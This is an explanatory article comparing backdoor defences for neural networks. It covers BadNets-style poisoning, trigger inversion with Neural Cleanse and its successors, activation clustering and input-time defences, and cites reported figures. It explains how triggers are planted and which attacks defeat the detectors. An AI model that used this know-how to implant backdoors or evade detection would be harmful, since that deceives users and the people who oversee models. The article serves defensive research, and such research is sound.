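# Backdoor defences compared: input purification, activation clustering and STRIP against trigger reverse engineering

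## What is a backdoor, and what can a defender inspect?

A backdoor in a neural network is hidden behaviour, trained into the model, that appears only when an input contains a particular pattern, object or phrase, called the trigger. The model does what its user expects on all other inputs. Many papers call it a Trojan instead of a backdoor. The first demonstrations date from 2017, and much of the research since has dealt with image classifiers, which assign each picture to one class from a fixed list. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*, a 2020 review by Gao, Doan and colleagues, also lists attacks on text, audio and game-playing systems.

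Backdoor defences differ in what they inspect. Neural Cleanse examines a trained model and tries to reconstruct the trigger from it. Activation clustering searches the training data for tampered examples. STRIP and Februus work on inputs as they arrive, STRIP by flagging suspicious ones and Februus by repairing them. Which of these a defender can use depends on how the attacker planted the backdoor and what the defender has access to.

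### A sticker on a stop sign

The standard example comes from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which used a network that finds traffic signs in photographs taken from a car and sorts them into stop signs, speed limits and warning signs. To implant a backdoor, Gu et al. copied stop-sign images from the training set, added a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note to each sign, labelled the copies as speed limits and trained the network on the enlarged set. The altered copies are poisoned examples. The yellow square is the trigger, and "speed limit" is the target class, the label the attacker wants triggered inputs to receive. The attack changes only the network's learned weights and leaves its architecture as the user specified it.

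The attack success rate, which is the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the target class, was 90.3%. Clean accuracy, which is the model's accuracy on inputs without a trigger, was 89.3%, against 90.0% for an honestly trained network. With a flower sticker in place of the square, the attack success rate rose to 93.7% and clean accuracy was slightly higher than the honest network's. The researchers then stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

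A user normally checks a model on held-out labelled examples and accepts it if accuracy reaches some target. This misses a backdoor because the examples don't contain the trigger, which only the attacker knows. In the journal version of *BadNets*, Gu, Liu and colleagues tried backdoors for all 90 ways of misreading one handwritten digit as another. The backdoored networks' error on clean digits stayed between 0.45% and 0.67%, around the 0.5% of a network without a backdoor. The user can't simply add stickers to the test set, because the attacker chooses the trigger's shape, colour, size and position.

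In the traffic-sign case, the averages hide a loss of accuracy on speed-limit signs. Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 82.9% with the yellow-square backdoor, and to 76.3% with a backdoor triggered by a third sticker, a picture of a bomb. A user with an honest network for comparison might have noticed the drop, but would hardly have needed the suspect network. Later backdoors reduced clean accuracy less. In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang, Yao and colleagues implanted one in a classifier of 43 German traffic signs that reached a 97.40% attack success rate with clean accuracy of 96.51%, against 96.83% for the clean model.

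The share of poisoned data an attack seems to need depends on whether it is measured against the whole training set or only the target class. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017) reports success rates above 90% from a small number of poisoned examples, which Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, put at roughly one in ten thousand of the training set. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, could not backdoor their own traffic-sign model when 10% or less of the target class was poisoned. These two figures are closer than they look. The one-in-ten-thousand attack was on a face recogniser trained on images from YouTube videos. In the version of that dataset that Wang and colleagues used, with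 1,283 people and about 375,600 training images, one in ten thousand is about 38 images, while the average person has about 290. If all 38 targeted one person, they would make up roughly a tenth of that person's class.

Backdoors are easy to confuse with adversarial examples because both make a classifier go wrong. An adversarial example is usually a small change computed for one particular input, and it works against a model that nobody has tampered with. In a backdoor attack, the attacker picks a convenient trigger in advance, trains the model to respond to it, and can then reuse it on many inputs. However, researchers can also craft a single patch that fools an untampered model on many inputs, which the review by Gao and colleagues likens to a "ghost" backdoor. A defence that searches a model for small patterns with large effects therefore can't treat such a pattern by itself as proof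 of tampering. Conventional data poisoning is easier to distinguish from a backdoor because it lowers accuracy in general, which ordinary testing reveals.

### Outputs, activations and gradients

The four defences use different quantities from inside a classifier or from its output. The output is a list of probabilities, one for each class, and the label is the class with the highest probability. STRIP needs only these probabilities from the model.

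A network's hidden layers sit between the input pixels and the output probabilities. Each unit in a layer takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant and applies a simple non-linear function to produce a number called its activation. Early layers tend to respond to edges and patches of colour, and later layers combine these into more complex shapes, so the activations of the last hidden layer are in effect a compact description of the image just before the model assigns a label. A backdoor can affect these internal activations. In one of their traffic-sign networks, Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons in the last image-processing layer that became active only when the trigger was in the picture. Activation clustering relies on this general kind of difference between poisoned and honest examples.

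A gradient measures how much one number in the network would change if another changed slightly. Training uses gradients to adjust the weights to reduce errors, but a defender can also compute them without changing the weights. Neural Cleanse uses gradients to adjust a candidate trigger until it makes the model assign images to a chosen class, and Februus uses them to locate the part of an image that contributed most to its label. Both therefore need access to the model's interior, known as white-box access, as does activation clustering. STRIP is a black-box method, so it could in principle run on a model the defender can only query.

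### Two kinds of attacker

Suppose a company trains its own classifier on traffic photographs it collected from crowdworkers and the web. An attacker who contributes to that collection can only add poisoned examples. Chen and colleagues assume an attacker of this kind, who may alter some fraction of the training examples, including their labels, but does not control the training process or the final model. Malicious data curators and compromised data sources both fit this description. The company can look at its data, and a stop sign labelled "speed limit" is an obvious mistake to anyone who opens the file, so the attacker wants the poisoned examples to be few and hard to spot. In some attacks the poisoned examples even keep correct labels.

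If the company cannot train a model itself, it may hire a contractor or download a ready-made model and adapt it. If the contractor or the model's publisher is the attacker, they face few restrictions. Gu and colleagues let this attacker poison the data, change the training settings, or write the weights by hand, so long as the model keeps the agreed architecture and passes the user's accuracy check. Adapting the model to a new task may not remove the backdoor. When Gu and colleagues retrained part of a backdoored American traffic-sign network on clean Swedish signs, its accuracy was 74.9% on clean images and 61.6% on images with the trigger sticker. For a network built the same way from a clean original, the sticker reduced accuracy by only 2.5 points.

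In this second situation, the user doesn't have the poisoned data. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, think an attacker is extremely unlikely to hand it over, and they conclude that defences which need it are ineffective here. Even a company that supplied the training images is no better off, because only the contractor's copy contains the poisoned examples.

The defender has an advantage when the attacker can only add data, rather than run the training. Guo and colleagues point out that a defender can examine the model or its inputs in either case, but can inspect the training set only when the defender's side controls the training. Activation clustering, which inspects the training set, therefore seems to have the narrowest use of the four defences. But it also faces a weaker attacker, since someone who only contributes photographs has much less scope to shape the model against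 a particular defence than someone who runs the training.

The review by Gao and colleagues lists six ways a backdoor can get into a model. Data collection matches the contributor of photographs, and outsourced training and pretrained models match the dishonest supplier. Tampered software libraries, training shared among many parties and changes made after deployment fit neither description very well.

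A second assumption, easier to overlook, is that the trigger works on any input. Wang and colleagues define a backdoor as sending arbitrary inputs to the target class, and the main experiments on STRIP and Februus assume the same. In the original traffic-sign attack, however, the researchers poisoned stop signs and reported success on stop signs. A backdoor whose trigger works only on inputs from certain original classes is called source-specific, or partial, and a defence that relies on the trigger working on every class may be less effective against it.

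### Where the four defences stand

A defender can inspect the training set, the model or the incoming input. The table lists what each defence inspects, when it runs and what it returns.

| Defence | What it inspects | When it runs | What it returns | Attacker it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | The finished model | Before the model goes into use | A verdict on the model, with the suspected target class and a reconstructed trigger | Supplies the model |
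| Activation clustering | The training set, through the activations of a model trained on it | After training, before use | A list of suspect training examples | Alters training data only |
| STRIP | Each incoming input | While the model is in use | An alarm on that input | Supplies the model |
| Februus | Each incoming input | While the model is in use | A repaired input, which the model then classifies | Supplies the model |

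If each method worked as intended on the carmaker's backdoored sign classifier, Neural Cleanse would detect a backdoor leading to "speed limit" before any car left the factory, and would produce an approximate image of the trigger, a square yellow sticker. Activation clustering would pick out a group of training pictures labelled "speed limit" that show stop signs with the sticker on them. STRIP would flag a picture only once a car's camera met a sign with the sticker. Februus would cut the sticker out of that picture, fill in the gap and pass the result to the classifier, which should then classify it as "stop".

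Given a list of suspect examples, the carmaker can delete them and retrain, or correct the labels and continue training. A finding that the whole model is backdoored is harder to act on. The carmaker could reject the model, but Wang and colleagues note that a user may have no other supplier and no original data to retrain with, so they also use the reconstructed trigger to filter inputs and repair the model.

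An alarm on a single input suits a door with face recognition, where the system can refuse entry and call a guard. It suits a moving car less well, because a car approaching a junction has to act on the sign in front of it and often can't discard the picture. *Februus* (Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2019) uses this difference to argue for purifying every input, so that the system never has to decide which ones carry a trigger. A genuine STRIP alarm is also strong evidence that the model itself is backdoored, since a trigger only works on a backdoored model. However, the defender gets this evidence only after an attack has begun.

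### How to count the errors

A method that raises alarms can make two kinds of error. The false rejection rate is the share of clean inputs that it flags as triggered, and the false acceptance rate is the share of triggered inputs that it passes as clean. Some papers instead report the true negative rate (one minus the false rejection rate) and the true positive rate (one minus the false acceptance rate).

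STRIP gives each input a score, and the defender sets the threshold for flagging it. A stricter threshold catches more triggered inputs but also flags more clean ones. Gao and colleagues treat false acceptance as the security problem and will tolerate somewhat more false rejection to reduce it. How much false rejection is tolerable depends on how many inputs the system classifies. A car that classifies 1,000 clean signs a day at a false rejection rate of 1% will raise about ten false alarms daily, and if attacks are rare, almost every alarm will be false.

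Februus rejects nothing, so it has no false rejection rate. Any damage it does to clean images while repairing them lowers clean accuracy, and any failure to remove triggers shows up in the remaining attack success rate. That rate can be compared, with some care, with STRIP's false acceptance rate. If the system discards every flagged input, the false acceptance rate is an upper bound on the attack success rate, because some of the triggered inputs that STRIP accepts will not be classified as the target class.

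Of the two defences that run before use, activation clustering is scored on individual training examples and Neural Cleanse on classes or whole models. Sample sizes vary with the unit. Gao and colleagues tested STRIP on 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered inputs for each trigger in their main experiments. Wang and colleagues' main detection test of Neural Cleanse included six infected models, so a single miss would have cut the detection rate by about 17 percentage points.

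## How does reverse engineering a trigger reveal a backdoored model?

Neural Cleanse starts with a trained model and some correctly labelled clean images. For each class, it searches for the smallest change that makes the model assign nearly all images to that class. If one class needs a much smaller change than the rest, the method reports a backdoor leading to that class, and the change it found serves as an approximate copy of the trigger. Researchers call this search trigger reverse engineering or trigger inversion. Most later inversion methods for images keep the basic search but alter its penalties, the final test for a backdoor, or the kind of change it allows.

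### The shortcut to the target class

To make a clean traffic-sign classifier label every picture as a speed limit sign, a change has to outweigh whatever each picture shows. A small yellow square is enough if the classifier is backdoored, because the model has learned to label any picture containing the square as a speed limit sign. Wang and colleagues describe this as a shortcut from the region of every other class into the region of the target class.

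Write δ(t) for the size of the smallest change that sends any input to class t, and |T| for the size of the attacker's trigger. Then, for a target class t and every uninfected class i:

δ(t) ≤ |T| ≪ δ(i)

The first inequality is true by definition if the trigger works on all inputs, since the trigger is one such change. A source-specific backdoor doesn't meet this condition. The second inequality is a guess about attackers, who usually want a trigger too small for people to notice. Much of the later criticism of Neural Cleanse concerns this guess.

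### Searching for a mask and a pattern

The search has two unknowns. The pattern Δ is a full-sized image that gives a colour for every pixel. The mask m gives each pixel a number between 0 and 1, which sets how far the pattern replaces the original colour. For an original image x, the altered image is:

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

Where the mask m is 1, the pixel takes the pattern's colour, and where m is 0, it keeps its own. A sticker needs only these two values, but the values in between let the mask change smoothly, which gradient-based search requires.

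For a candidate target class t and a model f, the method then looks for the m and Δ that minimise, over the clean images:

loss(t, f(x′)) + λ · |m|

The first term is the cross-entropy loss, which is large when the model gives class t a low probability. The second is the sum of the mask's values (its L1 norm), which for a mask of zeros and ones is the number of replaced pixels. The weight λ balances the two terms. If λ is too small, the mask covers too much of the picture, and if it is too large, the mask becomes too small to change the images' labels. Wang and colleagues adjust λ during the search so that more than 99% of the clean images end up in class t.

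The method repeats the search for every class, so a classifier of 43 traffic signs yields 43 candidate triggers. A clean model also yields one for every class, because some change will always push images into a given class. The method therefore looks for a backdoor by comparing the candidates' sizes.

### Finding the class that stands out

Neural Cleanse compares the classes of one model with each other, because mask sizes depend on image resolution and on how distinct the classes are, so no fixed cut-off would suit all models. It finds the median mask size, then the median of the classes' distances from it, called the median absolute deviation. A single extreme class barely changes this measure of spread but could greatly inflate a standard deviation. Multiplying the measure by 1.4826 puts it on the same scale as a standard deviation if the sizes follow a normal distribution. A class's anomaly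 index is its distance from the median divided by this scaled deviation. Neural Cleanse flags a class as infected if its index exceeds 2 and its mask is smaller than the median.

Wang and colleagues give an example in their code repository for a backdoored traffic-sign model. The median mask size is 64.47, the deviation is 13.24 and class 33 has a mask of size 16.12. The printed index is (64.47 − 16.12) / 13.24 = 3.65. This is correct only if the printed deviation already includes the factor of 1.4826, so the raw deviation must be about 8.93. The images have 32 × 32 = 1,024 pixels. An ordinary class needs a change equivalent to about 6% of the image, and class 33 needs 1.6%. The threshold of 2 corresponds to a mask of about 38 pixels in this model.

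A threshold of 2 is fairly low for a model with many classes. In a normal distribution, about 2.3% of values fall that far below the median, which would mean an average of about one false flag in a 43-class model and 29 in a model with 1,283 classes. Real mask sizes seem to produce fewer false flags than that, presumably because they can't fall below zero and so have a short lower tail.

### Six backdoored models

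Wang and colleagues backdoored four classifiers, one for handwritten digits, one for German traffic signs and two for faces (YouTube Face, with 1,283 people, and PubFig, with 65). Each trigger was a white square covering about 1% of the image. They also tested two face recognisers, each with 2,622 classes, that another team had backdoored by a different method, Trojan Attack, with triggers covering 7% of the image. The anomaly index was above 3 for all six backdoored models and below 2 for their clean versions.

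The method was less accurate on individual classes. On YouTube Face it flagged the true target class and 23 untargeted ones, and on one of the Trojan Attack models it flagged one untargeted class. Wang and colleagues consider this harmless because inputs really are easier to misclassify into the flagged classes than into the others, and repairing them reduces accuracy by less than one percentage point. That is reasonable for a user who intends to repair the model anyway, but the 24 flags on YouTube Face would not tell an investigator which class the attacker had targeted.

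Each search on YouTube Face took 14.6 seconds on one graphics processor, or 5.2 hours for all 1,283 classes. The larger Trojan Attack models could take up to 17 days. A search finds a rough answer in its first few steps and spends the rest refining it, so the researchers ran all the searches briefly and kept the 100 classes with the smallest masks. They completed the search only for those and another 100 chosen at random to estimate the normal spread. This cut the total to 1.3 hours. The anomaly index barely changed (3.92 instead of 3.91), and the number of classes wrongly flagged fell to nine.

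The reconstructed triggers worked at least as well as the real ones, with attack success rates above 97.5%, but they were not exact copies. In the four models with white squares, the reconstruction appeared in the right place but had some wrongly coloured pixels and was usually a little smaller, though on PubFig it was less than a third of the original's size. In the two Trojan Attack models, it appeared in a different part of the image, looked nothing like the original, and was about a tenth of its size in one model and a sixth in the other. One reason for these differences is that the penalty on mask size removes pixels the backdoor doesn't need. Another is that the model may have learned to respond to a wider range of patterns than the one the attacker used. The reconstruction is therefore more reliable as evidence that a backdoor exists than as a picture of the attacker's trigger.

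### Removing the backdoor

A reconstructed trigger also helps with repair. Wang and colleagues first used it to filter inputs. They found the 1% of neurons in the second-to-last layer that responded most strongly to the reconstructed trigger, and rejected any input that activated those neurons too strongly. At a false rejection rate of 5%, the filter missed fewer than 1.63% of triggered inputs on the four white-square models. It missed 4.3% and 28.5% on the two Trojan Attack models, probably because the reconstructed and original triggers activate rather different neurons in those models.

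A defender can also try to repair the model by switching off the neurons that respond to the trigger. On the traffic-sign model, disabling 30% of the neurons in one layer brought the attack success rate close to zero and lowered accuracy by 5.06 percentage points. On one Trojan Attack model, the same treatment nearly disabled the reconstructed trigger, but the attacker's real trigger still succeeded 87.3% of the time, so a defender who tested only the reconstruction would have wrongly concluded that the repair had worked.

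The most reliable repair was unlearning. The researchers took a tenth of the original training data (all of it for PubFig, which is small) and added the reconstructed trigger to a fifth of those images. They kept the correct labels, so a stop sign with the trigger was still labelled a stop sign, and trained the model for one more pass. For comparison, they retrained each model on clean images alone.

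| Model | Attack success before | After unlearning | After clean retraining | Clean accuracy before | After unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.90% | 0.57% | 93.37% | 98.54% | 97.69% |
| German traffic signs | 97.40% | 0.14% | 95.69% | 96.51% | 92.91% |
| YouTube Face | 97.20% | 6.70% | 95.10% | 97.50% | 97.90% |
| PubFig | 97.03% | 6.09% | 93.30% | 95.69% | 97.38% |
| Trojan Attack, square | 99.90% | 3.70% | 10.91% | 70.80% | 79.20% |
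| Trojan Attack, watermark | 97.60% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 71.40% | 78.80% |

Retraining on clean images alone barely weakened the backdoors in the first four models, so the reconstructed trigger was essential for removing them. In the Trojan Attack models, the same retraining would have removed most of the backdoor's effect. Retraining with the trigger reduced accuracy most in the traffic-sign model, by 3.6 points. The trigger probably didn't cause that loss, because retraining on clean images alone lowered the model's accuracy further, to 92.02%.

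### Large triggers and many triggers

Wang and colleagues also looked for attacks that would defeat their own method. Replacing the white square with one of random colours did not affect detection, but enlarging it did. On traffic signs, the target class no longer stood out from the others once the trigger exceeded 14 × 14 pixels, or 19% of the image. The limit was about 18% for handwritten digits and 39% for YouTube Face. It depends mostly on how large a change is needed to make the model assign inputs to an uninfected class, which tends to grow with the number of classes. An attacker who can use a large trigger without anyone noticing therefore has an advantage, particularly against a classifier with few classes.

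The outlier test also assumes that most classes are clean. When the researchers put separate backdoors into more than eight of the 43 traffic-sign classes, the infected classes no longer stood out enough for the test to flag them. The searches still found a smaller mask for every infected class than for any uninfected one, and the reconstructed triggers looked like the originals, so a person inspecting them might well have noticed the backdoors. Unlearning also worked without relying on the test. With all 43 classes infected, the researchers applied it to every class and reduced the average attack success rate to 2.83%.

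Each search returns only one trigger, so it misses any others that lead to the same class. In a test with nine white squares in different positions, all leading to the same class, a single run found and repaired only one. Three rounds of detection and repair reduced the success rate of all nine to below 5%, but a user would have to know to keep going. Later methods still have this weakness. According to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), which covers a US research programme on detecting backdoors, inversion is effective on more than half of the programme's datasets but can work poorly when several triggers share a target class or when the trigger resembles ordinary image content. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, also lists composite triggers, which have several parts, as difficult cases.

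### Triggers that nobody planted

Even with a small trigger and one infected class, the search may find the wrong pattern. A neural network's loss has many local minima, and some are patterns that fool the model but that no attacker planted. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *TABOR*, compared such false triggers with real ones on traffic signs. Some false triggers were very large or scattered over the image, while others were compact but covered the sign itself. Correct reconstructions also often spread beyond the real trigger.

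TABOR adds a penalty to the search for each of these faults. Two of them discourage large and scattered masks. For the third, the method cuts the masked area out of the image and checks that the model still recognises what is left, which it should do if the trigger sits in a corner and hides nothing important. The fourth checks the opposite case, in which the model sees only the trigger and should still choose the target class. TABOR then replaces mask size in the outlier test with a score that combines the same considerations:

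score = log(size) + log(scatter) − log(success) − log(accuracy without the trigger) − log(success of the trigger's key features alone)

A low score means a small, compact pattern that works reliably and doesn't cover the object. The outlier test itself stays the same.

On 20 backdoored traffic-sign models, Guo and colleagues measured how well each reconstructed mask overlapped the real trigger, using the F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect match. TABOR averaged 0.64 and Neural Cleanse 0.45. TABOR also identified the planted backdoors more reliably, though it typically flagged some classes that had no backdoor as well. Its penalties and the comparison both rest on the assumption that the trigger is a simple shape or symbol in a corner of the image, so the comparison favoured TABOR.

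Guo and colleagues also reported that Neural Cleanse often missed triggers between 6 × 6 and 14 × 14 pixels and flagged a clean traffic-sign model. This is hard to reconcile with the original results, in which Neural Cleanse handled white squares of similar sizes on the same dataset. Wang and colleagues write on their repository page that they have seen several cases of poor performance caused by incorrect configuration, which may partly explain the difference. Teams that propose a new method also have little reason to tune the old one carefully, so third-party tests deserve more weight here.

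*ABS* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of a false trigger. Liu, Lee and colleagues backdoored a classifier of small everyday images so that a yellow rectangle led to "airplane". Depending on its random starting point, Neural Cleanse found something close to the rectangle 60% of the time and a shape that probably represents a wing the other 40%. A wing is a legitimate reason to label a picture "airplane", and the wing pattern wasn't noticeably smaller than the patterns for other classes.

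ABS tests individual neurons before it searches for a trigger. It runs a clean image through the model, varies one neuron's activation while keeping the others in that layer fixed, and records how the class scores change. A neuron is suspect if some level of activation raises one class far above the others for every available image. For each of the ten most suspicious neurons, ABS then searches for a mask and pattern that activate that neuron strongly while leaving the rest of the layer almost unchanged. This is usually impossible for a benign neuron, because other neurons respond to the same parts of the image. Finally, ABS measures how often the pattern changes the model's labels for clean images that it didn't use in the search.

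Liu and colleagues tested ABS on 177 backdoored and 144 clean models, far more than the six pairs in the original work on Neural Cleanse, using only one clean image per class. The patterns from backdoored models succeeded on 77% to 100% of images. Clean models scored far lower for most combinations of dataset and network, but the highest-scoring ones reached 80% on two types of network. These high-scoring patterns looked like deer antlers. Most deer in the training images had antlers, so the network had learned to associate antlers with "deer" so strongly that pasting a pair into a picture could override the rest of it. No inversion method can rule out such natural shortcuts from the success rate alone, and a cut-off that suits one dataset may not suit another.

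ABS assumes that stimulating a single neuron is enough to bring out the backdoor, that each target class has one trigger, and that the trigger works on any input. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that more advanced attacks may break these assumptions.

### Triggers that change the whole picture

A photo filter or a slight warping of the image can also serve as a trigger. Such a trigger alters nearly every pixel, and does so differently in each picture, so no fixed mask and pattern can describe it. The penalty on mask size also steers the search away from changes that cover the whole image. ABS could handle simple photo filters. *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2022) is by a different team from Neural Cleanse. It moved the search from pixels to the network's internal activations.

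Their method, FeatureRE, relies on the observation that a trigger which works on any picture must produce much the same internal signal whatever the picture shows. They plotted the activations of six kinds of backdoored network and found that most triggered inputs lay close to a flat surface, called a hyperplane, on which the backdoor-related activations are nearly constant. FeatureRE splits the model at its last convolutional layer (the last image-processing layer) and applies the mask-and-pattern formula there:

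a′ = (1 − m) · a + m · t

Here a stands for the activations of a clean image, m is a mask that selects some of them, and t holds the values that the trigger would give the selected activations. Arbitrary activations may not correspond to any possible image, so a second neural network learns at the same time to transform real images so that they produce t. The transformed images must stay close to the originals, the selected activations must vary little from one image to the next, and the mask must cover no more than about 5% of the activations.

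FeatureRE also drops the comparison between classes. It calls a model backdoored if the reconstructed signal sends more than 80% of images to some target class. Infecting many classes at once therefore shouldn't hide a backdoor. In a test of an attack that sends images from each of ten classes to a different wrong class, FeatureRE judged 18 of 20 models correctly.

In the main comparison, with ten clean images per class, FeatureRE classified 93% of models correctly on average. K-arm, an earlier method that searches for pixel patterns, found all 20 networks with an ordinary patch trigger but none of the 20 with a photo-filter trigger. TABOR scored between 50% and 53% on filters, warping and triggers that vary with the input, which is little better than chance because half the models tested were clean. To repair a model, FeatureRE reverses the sign of the selected activations. This reduced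 the average attack success rate from 96.76% to 0.26%, with almost no loss of clean accuracy.

FeatureRE's main assumption, that the trigger's signal is independent of the rest of the image, can fail. When an attacker who knew about FeatureRE trained the model to violate this assumption, detection accuracy fell to 65%. The model's accuracy on clean inputs was also lower, at 87.36% compared with 94.34% for an ordinary backdoor. A buyer might notice this seven-point gap if they know what accuracy to expect, but could miss it on an unusual task with no comparable model.

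Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, went further and let the search discover what kind of change the attacker makes. One neural network, φ, converts the image into some other representation, the usual mask and pattern act on that representation, and a second network converts the result back into pixels:

x′ = φ⁻¹((1 − m) · φ(x) + m · t)

If φ leaves the image unchanged, this is the formula of Neural Cleanse. Otherwise, φ might convert the image to a form in which a colour filter or a warp is a small, fixed change. Across eight attacks and several types of network, the triggers UNICORN recovered succeeded on an average of 95.60% of unseen images. In a direct comparison on one network, UNICORN's triggers succeeded 99.61% of the time for a patch, compared with 92.40% for Neural Cleanse, and 99.95% of the time for warping, compared with 61.90%.

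These figures measure how well a recovered trigger works, not how reliably the method distinguishes a backdoored model from a clean one. A search with more freedom is more likely to find a transformation that also makes a clean model misclassify its inputs. UNICORN limits this risk by requiring the trigger's internal signal to determine the label regardless of the other activations. This requirement also makes the search more successful. Without it, the recovered triggers' average success on one network fell from 94.25% to 64.56%.

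BTI-DBF, which Xu and colleagues published in 2024, first identifies the activations that the model needs for correct labels and treats the rest as possible backdoor features. It then searches for a change to the image that disturbs those features while leaving the useful activations alone. The defender doesn't have to guess the size or shape of the trigger. However, *BAN* (2024) identifies a flaw in the first step. Nothing limits how many activations the method may count as useful, so it can end up counting all of them, leaving no backdoor features to search for. *BAN* includes a corrected version that constrains this choice.

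The quality of the reconstructed trigger matters most when a defender uses it to clean incoming images. *REFINE* (2025) describes a test of BTI-DBF on small everyday images. BTI-DBF reconstructed a patch trigger well and removed it from the images. When the trigger was blended faintly across the whole image, the reconstruction differed greatly from the original and the cleaning worked poorly. A purifier trained on a wrong trigger may damage an image's ordinary content and leave the real trigger in place, so *REFINE* argues for a defence that does not reconstruct triggers.

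### Image models without a fixed list of classes

*InverTune* (2025) applies inversion to CLIP, a model that matches images with written descriptions and that many developers adapt to their own tasks. It still uses a mask and pattern but runs the search in the space where CLIP compares images with text. The search usually converges within a few hundred steps. The method then uses the reconstructed trigger to find and adjust the parts of the model that respond to it.

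*CLIP-Inspector* (2026) covers versions of CLIP adapted to a list of classes by training the text prompts. It runs one search per class, as Neural Cleanse does, but uses unlabelled images unrelated to the task. Each search looks for a single change δ that, when added to every image, makes the images match the candidate class by the widest possible margin over the best-matching other class. Neural Cleanse allows strong changes to a few pixels, whereas δ has no mask and may alter every pixel, but by no more than 4 steps on a scale of 255 for each colour value. A bright sticker on a sign exceeds the colour limit, although the search might still find a faint pattern that sets off the same backdoor.

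Image generators pose a further problem because they don't sort pictures into classes. A diffusion model produces an image by removing noise in many small steps, and a backdoored one produces the attacker's chosen image when the starting noise contains the trigger. *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models* (2025) relies on the backdoored model removing part of the trigger along with the noise at each step. The defender searches for a trigger that accounts for this extra shift over many steps. An earlier method used only the first step and recovered triggers less well.

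## How does activation clustering find poisoned training examples?

A company that trained its own model can search the training set for poisoned examples, instead of examining only the model as Neural Cleanse does. Activation clustering finds them by comparing the model's activations on examples that share a label.

A backdoored model gives the same label to a genuine speed-limit sign and to a stop sign with the trigger sticker, but for different reasons. It labels the first based on the features of a speed-limit sign, and the second based on the features of a stop sign together with the sticker. Chen and colleagues expected this difference to appear in the activations of the last hidden layer.

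### From activations to two clusters

The defender first trains a network on the suspect data as usual, which implants the backdoor if the data is poisoned. The defender then runs every training example through the network, records the activations of the last hidden layer and groups them by class. Including activations from earlier layers made detection worse on handwritten digits.

Each record is a long list of numbers, and distances between points become less informative as the number of dimensions grows. Chen and colleagues therefore reduce each record to 10 numbers with independent component analysis, a method for finding directions in the data that vary independently of one another. Using 6 or 14 numbers worked about as well. Principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variation, was less effective.

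The next step splits each class in two with the 2-means algorithm. It places two centres among the points, assigns each point to the nearer centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. In these experiments, more than 99% of the poisoned examples were in a different cluster from the clean ones.

However, 2-means always returns two clusters, even for a class of speed-limit signs with no poisoned examples. A defender who deleted the smaller cluster of every class would throw away a large part of a clean dataset. The defender therefore needs a second test to determine whether either cluster is poisoned.

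### Three tests for a poisoned cluster

Chen and colleagues propose three such tests. The most reliable, exclusionary reclassification, removes a cluster, trains a new model on the remaining data and uses that model to classify the removed examples. Honest speed-limit signs should still come out as speed limits, because the new model has learned from the others. Stop signs with stickers should come out as stop signs, because the new model never learned what the sticker was supposed to mean. The score for a cluster is:

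score = (examples that receive their own label) / (examples that receive the most common other label)

A score below 1 suggests poison. Chen and colleagues tried the test on ten classes of digits, traffic signs and film reviews, each with and without poison. Poisoned clusters scored at most 0.13 and clean ones at least 3.54. Some of the published scores don't match the percentages printed beside them, but scores calculated from those percentages also put every cluster on the correct side of 1. The test also identifies the class that the poisoned examples came from, which helps with repair. Its drawback is that it requires training another model.

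Comparing the sizes of the two clusters takes much less computation. If 15% of a class is poisoned, one cluster should hold about 15% of the examples, whereas clean classes tend to split more evenly. The defender decides what share an attacker could plausibly have poisoned and flags any cluster smaller than that. The most uneven clean classes split 70/30, and a traffic-sign class with 30% of its examples poisoned split 71/29, so cluster size can't distinguish a heavily poisoned class from an uneven clean one.

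The third test uses the silhouette score, which compares each point's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the other cluster. A high score means two clusters describe the data well, which suggests the class contains poisoned examples. The table gives the results of all three tests for five of the ten classes.

| Class | Reclassification score, poisoned / clean | Smaller cluster, poisoned / clean | Silhouette score, poisoned / clean |
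|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 2 | 0.01 / 8.35 | 15% / 43% | 0.10 / 0.08 |
| Digit 4 | 0 / 15.47 | 15% / 30% | 0.22 / 0.09 |
| Speed-limit signs | 0.13 / 3.54 | 15% / 37% | 0.13 / 0.11 |
| Warning signs | 0 / 5.83 | 29% / 45% | 0.09 / 0.09 |
| Negative film reviews | 0.01 / 315.5 | 9% / 44% | 0.30 / 0.07 |

Chen and colleagues suggest a silhouette threshold between 0.10 and 0.15. A threshold of 0.12 would have caught eight of the ten poisoned classes without flagging a clean one. No threshold works for the warning-sign class, which scored 0.09 with and without poison. Two clusters may have described this class poorly, because it contains many different signs, from pedestrian crossings to merging lanes, and its poison came from two other classes. Chen and colleagues recommend using a trusted clean copy of the data to set the threshold, but that would not have helped here.

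### Reading the clusters

A person can also inspect the clusters. For pictures, Chen and colleagues arrange thumbnails of a cluster's images in a mosaic, or average the images into one. The average of one cluster labelled "0" looked like a 9.

Their text example is a classifier that sorts film reviews into positive and negative. Some of the training reviews labelled negative were really positive ones that ended with the signature "travelerthehorse", so the model learned to label any review with that signature as negative. Activation clustering split the negative class into clusters of 4,798 and 479 reviews. The researchers then ran a topic model, which finds groups of words that tend to occur together, on each cluster. The larger cluster's topics included "bad", "dull" and "never". The signature came first in both of the smaller cluster's topics, followed by words such as "good", "fun" and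 "funny", and one review in that cluster began "Best indie of the year". An investigator could have identified the signature as the trigger from these word lists without knowing about it beforehand.

### Results on digits, signs and mixed classes

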